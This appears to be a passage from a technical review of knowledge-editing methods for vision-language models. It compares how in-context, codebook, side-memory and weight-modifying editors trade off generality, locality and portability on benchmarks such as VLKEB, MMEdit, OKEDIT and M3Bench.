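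A model with edited weights has no such text to work from. Fine-tuning makes "Fort Smith" more likely after one photograph and one question, and nothing in its loss involves Arkansas. In their LLaVA-1.5 experiments, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned layer 31 of the language model and used MEND on layers 29 to 31, all at or near the end. When someone asks about the state, the earlier layers still process the picture as Wichita Falls. Editing the later layers can make the output "Fort Smith" more likely, but the change probably comes too late for the model to look up where Fort Smith is.

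The portability scores mostly fit this account. On LLaVA-1.5, IKE scores 23 points above the unedited model, while MEND only matches it and language-layer fine-tuning falls below it. Tuning the connector, which changes what the language model receives, gains 14 points. So whether the new identity arrives early enough for the model to use it may matter more than whether the editor changes weights. But an early change isn't enough, since tuning the vision side gains almost nothing on BLIP-2 and lowers portability on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL.

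*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) describes a related problem in text models, where edits computed only from single-hop prompts don't change the deeper MLP layers enough, and the model then does poorly on multi-hop questions. Its editor, IFMET, adds a second round of edits that uses a multi-hop prompt and changes deeper layers at the last token. This explanation doesn't transfer directly to VLKEB, where the weight edits are already in the last layers. But in both cases, an edit fitted to one question can fail to change the computation that another question needs.

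Having the answer in the prompt isn't enough either. SERAC also gives its counterfactual model the text of the edit, yet its average portability is only about two points above the baseline. Huang and colleagues compare SERAC in this setting to IKE with a single demonstration. SERAC's training may also contribute to the low score, because it trains the counterfactual model to give the edit's own answer to reworded questions. A model trained this way could well reply "Fort Smith" when asked for the state.

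Some of IKE's gain could also come from its 32 demonstrations, which show the model what a short answer looks like. Testing the same demonstrations without the new fact would measure this effect, but Huang and colleagues don't report such a test.

Generality is an easier test than portability, because the model only has to copy "Fort Smith" from the prompt.

### The test supplies the edit with every query

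In single editing, IKE puts the new fact before every test query, including the unrelated ones. SERAC's cache holds only one entry, so it can't retrieve the wrong edit. Huang and colleagues note that both editors benefit from this setup. They leave IKE out of their sequential tests because it needs the edit in its input, which they consider impractical in real use.

A small model separates the decision to apply an edit from what happens afterwards. Suppose an edit fires (that is, the editor applies it) with probability $p$ on queries within its scope and with probability $q$ on queries outside it. When it fires within scope, the system gives the new answer with probability $a$. When it doesn't fire, the base model gives that answer anyway with probability $b$, which is usually small. When the edit fires outside its scope, the old answer survives with probability $c$. Then

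$$\text{generality} = pa + (1-p)\,b, \qquad \text{locality} = 1 - q\,(1-c)$$

Generality rises with $p$ as long as $a$ is greater than $b$, and locality falls with $q$ as long as $c$ is below 1. With $a = 0.99$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0.10$, the formulas give these scores in percent:

| How the edit fires | $p$ | $q$ | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every query | 1 | 1 | 99.0 | 10.0 |
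| On all queries in scope and half of the others | 1 | 0.5 | 99.0 | 55.0 |
| On nearly all queries in scope and few others | 0.97 | 0.05 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Only on the closest matches | 0.6 | 0 | 59.4 | 100.0 |

When $p = q = 1$, generality equals $a$ and locality equals $c$. The edit then fires on every query, which causes both the high generality and the low locality. An editor that fired less often on unrelated queries would gain locality without losing any generality. Cheng and colleagues instead describe a tradeoff, in which memory-based editors lose image locality in exchange for generalizing well to new pictures.

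For IKE, $p$ and $q$ are 1 by design, so its locality scores on LLaVA-1.5 measure $c$ directly, giving about 0.69 on unrelated text questions and 0.14 on similar pictures. For SERAC, locality can't fall below $1 - q$, so its score gives a lower bound on $q$. An image locality of 1.91 percent means that SERAC's edit fired on at least 98 percent of the questions about similar pictures.

The model also shows why an editor that fires on every query isn't necessarily harmful. MEND's changed weights act on every query, so its $p$ and $q$ are also effectively 1, but its locality training keeps $c$ at about 0.90 on the same pictures.

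### A text-only matcher can't tell pictures apart

VLKEB's image-generality test changes only the photograph, so SERAC's text-only matcher receives exactly the question stored in its cache. For SERAC, this test therefore nearly repeats the reliability test, and the two scores differ by at most 0.22 points on all five models.

Agreement between scores this close to 100 percent would prove little by itself, but the scores diverge in the sequential runs. After ten further edits to LLaVA-1.5, SERAC's text generality falls from 97.46 to 74.64 percent, while its reliability and image generality both stay at 98.56. Changing the photograph doesn't affect which stored edit is matched, but rewording the question can make it resemble another edit more than its own.

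The same matcher also responds to similar questions about other pictures, and VLKEB has many of them. Ma, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *ComprehendEdit*, introduced a benchmark with more varied questions. For an extended version of the paper, they had a language model sort the questions in older benchmarks by type. It classed 8,089 of 8,164 VLKEB questions as object recognition, compared with 4,854 of the 8,439 visual questions in MMEdit, so almost every VLKEB question asks, in some form, what the picture shows.

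But similar wording can't be the whole explanation, because SERAC's image locality is also below 6 percent on MMEdit's visual questions, where the unrelated questions come from another collection. Cheng and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both attribute this to the lack of any constraint on image locality in SERAC's training. A matcher that has only had to reject trivia questions without pictures could learn to accept almost any question about a picture.

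Ma and colleagues' editor, HICE (Hierarchical In-Context Editing), suggests that training matters. HICE works much like IKE but first checks the text of the question. It applies an edit only if a classifier, trained on questions inside and outside the benchmark's domain, accepts the question. The question also must not be too similar to any on a list of outside questions that are hard to classify. On MMEdit's visual questions with MiniGPT-4, adding the list and richer text features to a simpler version of the check raised image locality from 36.04 to 81.58 percent, while text generality fell only from 91.78 to 90.39 percent.

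So a text-only check can work when unrelated questions are worded differently, but on VLKEB the wording is so similar that the check has to use the picture.

### Demonstrations teach the model when to copy

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, built an in-context editor that uses the picture in both the check and the prompt. Their editor, VICE (Visual In-Context Editing), keeps the base model frozen and has three main parts:

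- An image summary describes the visual evidence relevant to the edit question and separates it from distracting details. LLaVA-1.5 writes it without seeing the new answer.
- Retrieved demonstrations show the model how to use a new fact. As well as IKE's copy, update and retain examples for text, they include update and retain examples for pictures.
- A learned scope check decides whether a stored edit applies to the query.

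For the Fort Smith edit, the summary might mention the buildings and streets in the photograph. This partly fixes a problem with IKE, whose new fact refers to "the picture" without identifying which one.

The scope check combines CLIP vectors for the picture and the question, and a small trained network maps the result to a new vector $z$ of length one. VICE then compares $z$ with the vector $z_m$ of each stored edit:

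$$\rho = \max_{m}\; z^{\top} z_m$$

If $\rho$ is at least 0.65, VICE puts the best-matching edit and its demonstrations in the prompt. Otherwise the base model answers the question without them. Training makes reworded questions and related pictures more similar to their own edit. It also penalizes any unrelated query whose similarity to a stored edit exceeds 0.5.

Wang, Wu and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested single edits to LLaVA-1.5 on MMEdit's visual questions. These are the scores in percent:

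| Version | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VICE | 100 | 88 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Without the learned scope check | 100 | 86 | 96 | 100 | 85 |
| Without image summaries | 75 | 46 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Without demonstrations | 32 | 30 | 27 | 100 | 100 |

Removing the demonstrations lowers reliability the most, from 100 to 32 percent. Even without them, the prompt template that Wang, Wu and colleagues print contains the new answer three times. If the ablation removed only the demonstrations, LLaVA-1.5 mostly failed to use an answer that was in its prompt. An unedited model may score close to 30 percent through partial credit. The template also includes an instruction to use the current picture as visual evidence, which could encourage the model to answer from the picture instead of the new fact.

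HICE shows a similar effect on MiniGPT-4. With the new fact in the prompt but no retrieved demonstrations, reliability was 75.86 percent and text generality was 15.44 percent. Adding demonstrations raised them to 95.60 and 91.78 percent. The size of the effect depends on the model and the prompt. On MC-MKE, for example, InstructBLIP followed about two-thirds of edits without demonstrations.

The partial versions also suggest why these editors do so well on new pictures. Without image summaries, VICE scores 80 percent on new pictures and 75 percent on the original ones, but only 46 percent on reworded questions. HICE without demonstrations also does far better on the original wording than on a new one. These models seem to copy most readily when the user's question repeats the question in the new fact. The image-generality test always repeats that question, so a high score is weak evidence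 that the model recognized the same thing in a second photograph.

Demonstrations can also teach a model when not to copy the edited fact. Zheng and colleagues reported that, in text models, IKE changed similar but unrelated facts less than gradient-based editors did. IKE's poor image locality on VLKEB is therefore not inherent to in-context editing, and may partly reflect a lack of demonstrations there that show the model keeping its original answer.

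### Does high generality have to cost locality?

Wang, Wu and colleagues also varied the similarity threshold from 0.50 to 0.85, again with LLaVA-1.5 on MMEdit's visual questions. They kept the base model, stored edits and demonstrations the same, so the experiment changed only how easily a question triggers a stored edit.

Raising VICE's threshold from 0.50 to 0.65 increased image locality from 75.0 to 97.2 percent and reduced image generality only from 98.4 to 96.9 percent. At 0.85, VICE rejected too many related pictures, and image generality fell to 65.3 percent.

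The trade-off is steep only when the threshold is near either end of its range. In between, most related queries score above the threshold and most unrelated ones score below it, so both metrics can be high.

Reliability hardly changes over the whole range of thresholds. When a user repeats the edited picture and question, the query vector equals the stored one. Both have length one, so their similarity is exactly 1 and the editor applies the edit at any threshold.

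In an audit of the scope check at 0.65, VICE wrongly rejected 3.1 percent of queries with a new picture and wrongly accepted 5.7 percent of unrelated picture questions, so $p = 0.969$ and $q = 0.057$ in the firing model. Image generality was also 96.9 percent, which suggests that nearly all the failures on new pictures came from the check. The check accepted 98 percent of reworded questions, but text generality was only about 88 percent, so most failures on these questions happened after the edit had fired.

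With $q = 0.057$ and image locality at 97.2 percent, the locality formula gives an estimate of about 0.5 for $c$, so roughly half the answers stay the same when an edit is triggered by mistake. For IKE on the same benchmark, $c$ was below 0.04 with both BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. The retain demonstrations may explain part of this difference, but the models differ and the estimate of 0.5 is based on a small number of errors.

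VICE also does well on VLKEB, where the unrelated pictures resemble the edited ones. After single edits to LLaVA-1.5, it scored 96.72 percent on image generality and 99.98 percent on image locality. Captions are harder, with 98.91 percent reliability but only 79.61 percent image generality.

These results show that an editor can generalize widely without damaging unrelated answers. They don't show that one scope check would work everywhere, because Wang, Wu and colleagues train a separate check for each benchmark, using unrelated examples from that benchmark's training set. A deployed system would receive queries no one had collected in advance.

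### Damage to questions of the same kind

Many locality tests use questions that look quite different from the edit. Ma and colleagues argue that this hides damage to the model's answers on questions of the same kind as the edit. In their example, a model mistakes a parrot for an eagle. After the correction, it may also call a gorilla a parrot, although it identified the gorilla correctly before.

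*ComprehendEdit* contains 17,932 questions covering eight tasks, including counting, reading text in pictures and judging spatial relationships. It adds two metrics that use real questions from the same source as the edit. The Knowledge Generalization Index (KGI) is the share of questions the model used to get wrong that it answers correctly after the edit. The Knowledge Preservation Index (KPI) is the share of previously correct answers that remain correct:

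$$M_{\text{KPI}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D_e}\;\mathbb{E}_{s' \in D_{\text{KPI}}(s)}\;\mathbb{1}\{f'(i', x') = y'\}$$

Here $s$ is an edit from the test set $D_e$, and $D_{\text{KPI}}(s)$ contains other examples from the same source that the base model answered correctly. Each example $s'$ has a picture $i'$, a question $x'$ and a correct answer $y'$. To save computation, Ma and colleagues test only the four most similar and four least similar examples, measuring similarity by picture in one version and by question in another.

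IKE did poorly on both metrics. MEND's KGI was also limited, but it preserved many more answers on *ComprehendEdit* than on MMEdit. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider variety of questions in their benchmark, which makes the test questions less similar to the edit.

KPI is more useful than KGI for judging an edit. Correcting the model's answer about one picture of a parrot should leave its correct answer about a gorilla unchanged. It isn't clear that the edit should also stop the model from misidentifying other birds, so a low KGI may not be a failure.

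HICE's results show how much an ordinary locality test can miss. This table compares two versions, using MiniGPT-4 on MMEdit's visual questions, with one nearest and one farthest example for KPI:

| Version of HICE | Text generality | Image locality | KPI, chosen by picture | KPI, chosen by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and a simple check | 91.78 | 36.04 | 8.92 | 46.20 |
| Demonstrations and the full check | 90.39 | 81.58 | 8.80 | 46.34 |

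The full check more than doubles image locality but barely changes KPI. It seems to have learned to recognize questions from another collection, not to tell which picture an edit was about. In the firing model, $q$ dropped on questions from another collection but stayed high on questions of the same kind.

The KPI scores themselves are harder to interpret. An unedited model should score 100 percent by definition, but when Ma and colleagues used four examples at each end, no editor exceeded 25 percent on MMEdit's visual questions, not even MEND, which leaves most answers to outside picture questions unchanged. The low scores could partly reflect how Ma and colleagues selected or graded the questions. The near-match between the two HICE checks' KPI scores is better evidence than the scores' absolute values.

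Wang, Wu and colleagues don't report KPI for VICE. VICE's high image locality on VLKEB suggests that it would do better on KPI than HICE, because VLKEB's unrelated queries resemble the edit in both picture and wording.

### Does the edit follow the object or its background?

A second photograph of the same thing often has a similar setting, so an edited model could pass the image-generality test by responding to the background. Wang, Wu and colleagues built WATERBIRD-EDIT to test for this. The model must say whether the bird in a photograph is a land bird or a water bird. The right answer depends on the species, but the background may show either land or water.

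The test uses 500 photographs that the base model mislabelled. An editor corrects these errors one after another, and the evaluators then show the model a different photograph of each species. They compare scores across the four combinations of bird and background. The performance gap is the average score minus the score for the worst combination.

| Editor | Average | Water bird, water background | Water bird, land background | Land bird, water background | Land bird, land background | Gap |
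|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.2 | 60.9 | 80.6 | 98.5 | 94.3 | 24.3 |
| LiveEdit | 83.8 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 67.7 | 96.2 | 16.1 |
| VICE | 93.4 | 88.7 | 94.6 | 96.2 | 93.7 | 4.7 |

LiveEdit, a recent editor for vision-language models, changes hidden states through small added modules. It does worst on land birds in front of water, which is consistent with it using a water background as a cue for water birds.

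Fine-tuning fails in the opposite direction, scoring lowest on water birds in front of water. This may be because 107 of the 125 edit photographs with a water background show land birds, so a model that learned from the background would associate water with the answer "land". Neither failure is visible in the average scores of 85.2 and 83.8 percent.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also removed the backgrounds and kept only the birds. Fine-tuning improved from 85.2 to 87.8 percent and LiveEdit from 83.8 to 92.4, so the backgrounds had been misleading both. VICE fell from 93.4 to 89.0 percent. VICE may partly use the background too, or its scope check may work less well on cut-out pictures.

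VICE's smaller gap is encouraging, but VICE and the test have the same designers. With only two possible answers, even an edit retrieved at random would give the right answer about half the time. The comparison with fine-tuning also comes after 500 edits to the same model, so some of the fine-tuned model's errors could come from forgetting earlier corrections instead of relying on backgrounds.

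## Do codebook and side-memory editors generalize as well?

GRACE and WISE change what one layer computes instead of adding the new fact to the prompt, so the model can't copy the fact from the prompt. In the most direct comparison, on medical questions, GRACE generalizes clearly worse than LoRA fine-tuning. BalancEdit, a newer codebook editor built for vision-language models, comes closer to LoRA. All the WISE results below come from text models.

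### A comparison on medical images

*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) introduced M3Bench, which has 16,276 questions about 1,398 medical images, mostly X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The paper tested two codebook editors (GRACE and BalancEdit) and two weight-modifying editors (MEND and LoRA) on four medical models and two general ones. The models generated their answers without teacher forcing.

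One of the ten tasks measures reliability. Eight more test generality and locality under four kinds of change:

- Image: the edit question comes with a new image, which shows either the same finding or something unrelated.
- Text: the question changes, either to a rewording of the edit question or to one about something else.
- Modality: the same disease appears in another view or another kind of scan.
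- Composition: the image shows several findings at once.

The tenth task asks about a later scan of the same patient, when the disease may have changed or gone.

Zhu and colleagues define generality as the share of previously wrong answers that the edit corrects, and locality as the share of previously correct answers that stay correct. Their text locality test always includes an image, unlike VLKEB's, which uses text-only questions.

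These are their scores for LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, after one edit and after 200 edits to the same model:

| Editor | Edits | Reliability | Image generality | Text generality | Image locality | Text locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| LoRA | 200 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| BalancEdit | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
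| BalancEdit | 200 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| GRACE | 1 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GRACE | 200 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| MEND | 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| MEND | 200 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

After 200 edits, image generality is highest for LoRA (0.95) and lowest for MEND (0.12), the two editors that change the model's weights. The codebook editors fall in between. Both families average about 0.53, so knowing whether an editor changes the weights wouldn't help predict its score.

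MEND's result probably reflects this setup. Its reliability is 0.26 after a single edit, whereas it was close to 100 percent on VLKEB. BalancEdit and LoRA still reached 1.00 under the same conditions, even though free generation is stricter than teacher forcing. Zhu and colleagues trained MEND's editing network for one pass over their data, which may not have been enough.

LoRA generalizes well, but after 200 edits the model has lost almost all of its correct answers to other questions. LoRA's text locality is 0.03, compared with 0.71 for BalancEdit.

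Single edits give a cleaner test of generalization, because earlier edits can't interfere. LoRA has the highest score, or ties for it, on both kinds of generality for all six models:

| Editor | Image generality, lowest to highest | Text generality, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| BalancEdit | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.52 to 0.81 |
| GRACE | 0.50 to 0.91 | 0.17 to 0.49 |
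| MEND | 0.29 to 0.72 | 0.32 to 0.51 |

BalancEdit matches LoRA on reworded questions for two of the six models and is two points behind on a third. GRACE does poorly on reworded questions for all six models, but it nearly matches LoRA on new images for one recent general model, Qwen3.5-2B (0.91 compared with 0.94).

GRACE also sometimes fails on the edited example itself. When someone repeats the edited image and question, the hidden state is at distance zero from the key, so GRACE must apply the stored value. The six models still answered correctly only 57 to 77 percent of the time. Some of GRACE's failures on new queries therefore probably happen after it has applied the stored value, and a wider radius wouldn't fix those.

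Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MultiMedBench*, also report that current editors struggle to generalize on medical image questions, especially in complex clinical workflows.

### What a narrow radius does

A radius that is too small keeps a GRACE edit from reaching related queries. *BalancEdit* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an edit that renames HP computers "Lenovo". After a GRACE edit, the model outputs "Lenovo" for the edited picture but still outputs "HP" for another picture of an HP computer. IKE and MEND edits apply too broadly, so the edited models also output "Lenovo" for a Dell computer and for a completely black image.

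To measure both kinds of failure, Guo and colleagues built OKEDIT, a set of 5,046 test edits with ten generality queries per question and locality queries that resemble the edit. These are their scores in percent:

| Editor | MiniGPT-4: text generality | Image generality | Locality | BLIP-2: text generality | Image generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.40 | 72.21 | – | 13.96 | 15.22 | – |
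| Fine-tuning | 99.45 | 99.38 | 5.52 | 99.54 | 96.77 | 0.43 |
| MEND | 90.80 | 95.39 | 36.20 | 82.82 | 88.25 | 28.89 |
| IKE | 97.78 | 99.76 | 17.45 | 94.20 | 99.66 | 13.29 |
| GRACE | 28.31 | 29.46 | 99.99 | 50.67 | 28.30 | 94.48 |
| BalancEdit | 99.87 | 76.46 | 53.14 | 98.89 | 65.38 | 61.18 |

GRACE has the lowest generality and the highest locality on both models, as expected from an editor that seldom fires. But on MiniGPT-4 its generality is well below the unedited model's 45.40 and 72.21 percent. A narrow radius can't explain this, because an edit that doesn't fire leaves the original answer in place. Either the edits fired and produced wrong answers, or the rows for GRACE and the unedited model use different scoring.

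BalancEdit carries almost every edit over to reworded questions. On new images it trails fine-tuning, MEND and IKE by 19 to 34 points. Its score of 76.46 percent on MiniGPT-4 is only four points above the unedited model's, while on BLIP-2 the gain is 50 points.

### How BalancEdit chooses a radius

BalancEdit differs from GRACE in how it sets the radius and in what it stores. Each BalancEdit entry holds a fine-tuned copy of a whole layer, similar to WISE's side memory, instead of the single vector that GRACE stores. The entry's key is the average hidden state over the whole input.

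For each edit, BalancEdit makes two further queries. The positive example keeps the image and rewords the question, so the edit should apply to it. The negative example keeps the question and replaces the image with a black one, so the edit should not apply. If $d_{\text{pos}}$ and $d_{\text{neg}}$ are their distances from the key, the radius is

$$\epsilon = (1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{pos}} + \alpha\,d_{\text{neg}}$$

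Suppose the Fort Smith edit has a reworded question at distance 1 and a black image at distance 6. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the radius is $0.8 + 1.2 = 2$. A second photograph of Wichita Falls at distance 1.8 would trigger the edit, and a photograph of another city at distance 2.5 would not. The radius would be larger if the black image were farther away.

This needs no training data beyond the edit, but neither example is a real borderline case. Rewording a question shows how much the hidden state varies with wording, but little about how much it varies between photographs of one city. A black image may lie much farther from the key than a photograph of another city does.

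Guo and colleagues' extreme settings support this. When the black image alone set the radius on MiniGPT-4, image generality was 95.19 percent but locality was only 16.30 percent, so many unrelated queries must have been closer to the key than the black image was. When the reworded question alone set the radius, locality was 100 percent but image generality was only 24.22 percent. Text generality was 45.94 percent, which makes sense if about half of all other rewordings are farther from the key than the one BalancEdit used.

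(The results for these extremes give $\alpha$ the opposite meaning from the printed formula, with $\alpha = 1$ standing for the reworded question alone. Zhu and colleagues follow the formula, so a value of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in both papers.)

On BLIP-2, using a randomly chosen unrelated example instead of a black image as the negative example lowered image generality from 65.38 to 49.12 percent and raised locality by about four points.

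Guo and colleagues acknowledge that similarity lookup struggles with questions that need another step of reasoning. The question "In which state is the location in the image situated?" might fall outside the Fort Smith edit's radius, in which case the model would answer "Texas". If it fell inside, the query would go through a layer fine-tuned to produce "Fort Smith". The results in this section don't include portability, so we can't tell which failure is more common.

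### Why one radius doesn't suit every model

Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause of these difficulties in the geometry of the hidden states. They ran 4,000 pairs of medical images and texts through three models and compared 1.5 million pairs of the resulting vectors. The average cosine similarity was about 0.8 and none was below zero, so the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

They also report the mean resultant length, which is the length of the average vector after scaling every vector $x_i$ to length one:

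$$R = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \Big\rVert, \qquad R^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} x_i^{\top}x_j$$

The second equation shows that with many vectors, $R^2$ is almost exactly the average cosine. The reported $R$ of about 0.9 gives an average cosine of about 0.81, so the two measures describe the same crowding. Medical training seems to increase this crowding. On a mix of the two datasets, $R$ was 0.839 for the general model Gemma and 0.890 for its medical version, MedGemma, so the average cosine rose from about 0.70 to 0.79.

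Crowding makes the radius hard to set. If most distances from a key fall in a narrow range, a slightly larger radius can make an edit apply to almost all queries instead of almost none. The range differs between models, so a radius that works well for one can be useless for another.

A model can still distinguish concepts whose vectors have a high cosine similarity. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, yet the second number separates them perfectly. A large component shared by all vectors raises every cosine without removing the differences between them. An editor needs related queries to be closer to the key than unrelated ones.

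BalancEdit's firing rates suggest that often they are not. Zhu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and recorded how often test queries triggered an edit. In both columns for each model, the question is the same as in the edit and only the image changes:

| $\alpha$ | LLaVA-Med: image with the same finding | LLaVA-Med: unrelated image | BioMed-Qwen: image with the same finding | BioMed-Qwen: unrelated image |
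|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 35% | 68% | 96% |
| 0.10 | 60% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.20 | 88% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

At $\alpha = 0.05$, an image with the same finding triggers an edit 24 percent of the time on LLaVA-Med and 68 percent on BioMed-Qwen, so the setting needs adjusting for each model. But unrelated images trigger edits at least as often as matching ones in every row. Although the comparison is rough because the two tests use different sets of edits, it suggests that the lookup isn't matching images by medical finding, and no choice of radius would correct that.

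Reworded questions triggered an edit at least 98 percent of the time at every setting. This is probably because BalancEdit's key averages over the whole input. If image vectors make up most of that input, changing a few words hardly moves the average, while a new image moves it a lot. GRACE shows the reverse pattern in M3Bench, scoring higher on new images than on reworded questions for all six models. If its key came from the last token, as in the original method for generating text, wording could have influenced it more.

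GRACE's low scores in M3Bench may come mainly from the stored value failing to produce the right answer, rather than from a very small radius. Zhu and colleagues used cosine distance with a starting radius of 1.0. If they define that distance in the usual way, as one minus the cosine, any query with a positive cosine falls inside the radius, and all the pairs they measured had a positive cosine. A single GRACE edit would then apply to almost every query.

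M3Bench's generality scores in the same experiment appear not to match its stated definition. At $\alpha = 0.01$, BalancEdit fired on none of LLaVA-Med's matching images, yet its generality score was 0.37. By the stated definition it should have been zero, because an edit that doesn't fire can't correct anything. The scores in this experiment may be plain accuracy, in which case 0.37 is roughly the unedited model's accuracy. If the main results use the same scoring, GRACE's image generality of 0.43 after 200 edits is only slightly better than no edit, though LoRA would still lead.

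A larger radius causes another problem when a model receives many edits. If a new edit falls inside an existing layer copy's region, BalancEdit trains that copy further, so wide regions make unrelated edits share one copy. On Huatuo-7B, another medical model, 200 edits used 131 separate copies at $\alpha = 0.01$ but only one at $\alpha = 0.5$, and reliability fell from 0.93 to about 0.47.

### Edits that spread too far or not far enough

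To see why LoRA damages unrelated answers, Zhu and colleagues edited Huatuo-7B only on questions about the brain and the lungs, then examined its hidden states for those topics and for the abdomen and the heart. LoRA moved the average hidden state for all four topics, while BalancEdit moved almost only the two edited ones. When they repeated the LoRA edits in 100 separate runs, changed answers spread over a broad area around the edited examples.

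This fits LoRA's poor locality. But besides having no gate, LoRA trained every MLP block of the language model, while BalancEdit changed only the last one, so some of LoRA's wider effect could come from editing more layers.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues edited the model on scans showing only one of four conditions, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, and tested it on scans showing the same condition together with others. Before editing, the model's hidden states for the two kinds of scan overlapped heavily. LoRA brought the average hidden states closer together, whereas BalancEdit often pushed them apart, presumably because its edits affected the single-condition scans but missed many of the others.

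After 200 edits to LLaVA-Med, LoRA scored 0.68 on generalizing to images with several findings, compared with 0.23 for BalancEdit and 0.06 for GRACE. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a spherical region is the wrong shape for such cases. But overlap between single and multiple findings of the same disease should help a spherical region, because it brings related images close to the key. The difficulty more likely comes from other diseases occupying the same area.

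Two of BalancEdit's failures on Huatuo-34B show that one editor can be both too narrow and too broad. In one, an edit taught the model to recognize a brain lesion, but the model missed it when the same patient's image contained a second lesion. In the other, an edit corrected the model's diagnosis to consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung). Three months later the patient's lungs were clear, but the edited model still reported consolidation. The unedited model had answered correctly. A follow-up scan of the same patient looks very similar to the first, so it probably falls well inside the edit's radius.

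### Storing LoRA updates behind a gate

BalancEdit and LoRA differ in when an edit applies and in what it changes. To separate these two differences, Zhu and colleagues built a hybrid, BELoRA. It keeps BalancEdit's keys and $\alpha$, but each entry stores LoRA updates, which can cover several layers. When a query matches an entry, the model uses that entry's updates. Otherwise it runs unchanged.

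The table compares BELoRA with the two methods it combines, LoRA and BalancEdit, on Huatuo-7B. The scores for LoRA and BalancEdit come from runs of 200 edits, and those for BELoRA appear to as well. Both versions of BELoRA in the table also edit the connector.

| Editor | Reliability | Image generality | Text generality | Image locality | Text locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
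| BalancEdit | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| BELoRA, late layers | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| BELoRA, middle and late layers | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

With updates in the middle and late layers, BELoRA generalizes better than LoRA and preserves far more of the model's correct answers to other questions. Its image generality is also more than double BalancEdit's, although both use the same kind of gate, so the gate alone can't explain BalancEdit's low score on this model. What the entry stores and how deep in the model it acts seem to matter at least as much.

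BELoRA doesn't solve the harder clinical cases. On follow-up scans, both versions of BELoRA score about 0.3, compared with 0.57 for LoRA and 0.60 for BalancEdit. Adding the remaining layers of the language model raises reliability further, but the score for generalizing an edit to images with several findings falls to 0.16.

### GRACE and WISE on text models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindBridge*, compared GRACE and WISE with their own text editor after 10,000 edits. They used two standard datasets. In Counterfact, the new facts are false and the locality questions concern other subjects with the same attribute. ZsRE contains ordinary questions and answers. These are the scores for GPT-J, in percent:

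| Editor | Counterfact: reliability | Text generality | Locality | ZsRE: reliability | Text generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.09 | 0.29 | – | 23.01 | 22.25 | – |
| GRACE | 100 | 0.29 | 99.08 | 100 | 3.13 | 100 |
| WISE | 18.38 | 12.08 | 3.85 | 36.88 | 34.53 | 99.51 |

The Counterfact results are the clearest example of a codebook editor with too small a radius. GRACE got every edit question right, but its score on reworded questions was the same as with no edit. On ZsRE, as on OKEDIT, its generality was lower than the unedited model's, possibly because the unedited model got partial credit for individual tokens and GRACE did not.

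*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) describes poor generalization as typical of editors that store fixed activation patterns. The paper's own text editor also looks up past edits by their activations, but it compares only which features are most active. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, reworded questions shared clearly more of these features with their edits than unrelated questions did. So a lookup can tolerate new wording if it ignores enough detail in the activations.

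WISE has a different weakness in the *MindBridge* results. On ZsRE, GPT-J learned little from the edits, although most of what it learned carried over to reworded questions. Its score rose by 13.9 points on the edit questions and by 12.3 points on the reworded ones. On Counterfact, about two-thirds of the gain carried over.

WISE's locality also varies widely between tests, from 99.51 percent on ZsRE to 3.85 percent on Counterfact. The original weights would have given the original answers, so the router must have sent at least 96 percent of the Counterfact locality questions to the side memory. With 10,000 edits, the shared threshold may have become low enough to admit almost any question of the same form as the edits.

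These figures probably show WISE at its worst. In its developers' tests on LLaMA-2-7B, reliability was still 0.77 after 1,000 edits. Li and colleagues used ten times as many edits and kept the default settings for every competing editor.

### A side memory tested on pictures

*ROSE* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) didn't test WISE, but its editor has a similar design. It freezes the model and trains a copy of one MLP matrix, and a gate controls which queries use the copy. Unlike WISE's router, the gate compares each query with stored edits, scoring image and text similarity separately. For a query to use the copy, both scores must exceed 0.4, and normally at least one must exceed 0.96. The best value for the higher threshold is so close to 1 that it suggests hidden states are close together in LLaVA-1.5 too.

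After one VLKEB edit to LLaVA-1.5, ROSE generalized better to new wording than language-layer fine-tuning and MEND did, but slightly worse to new photographs. Its text generality was 98.85 percent, compared with 87.00 percent for fine-tuning and 91.28 percent for MEND. Its image generality was 88.87 percent, compared with 92.22 and 90.22 percent. The gaps on photographs are too small to mean much, because ROSE's own image generality was about 5 points higher, at 93.80 percent, after 100 edits.

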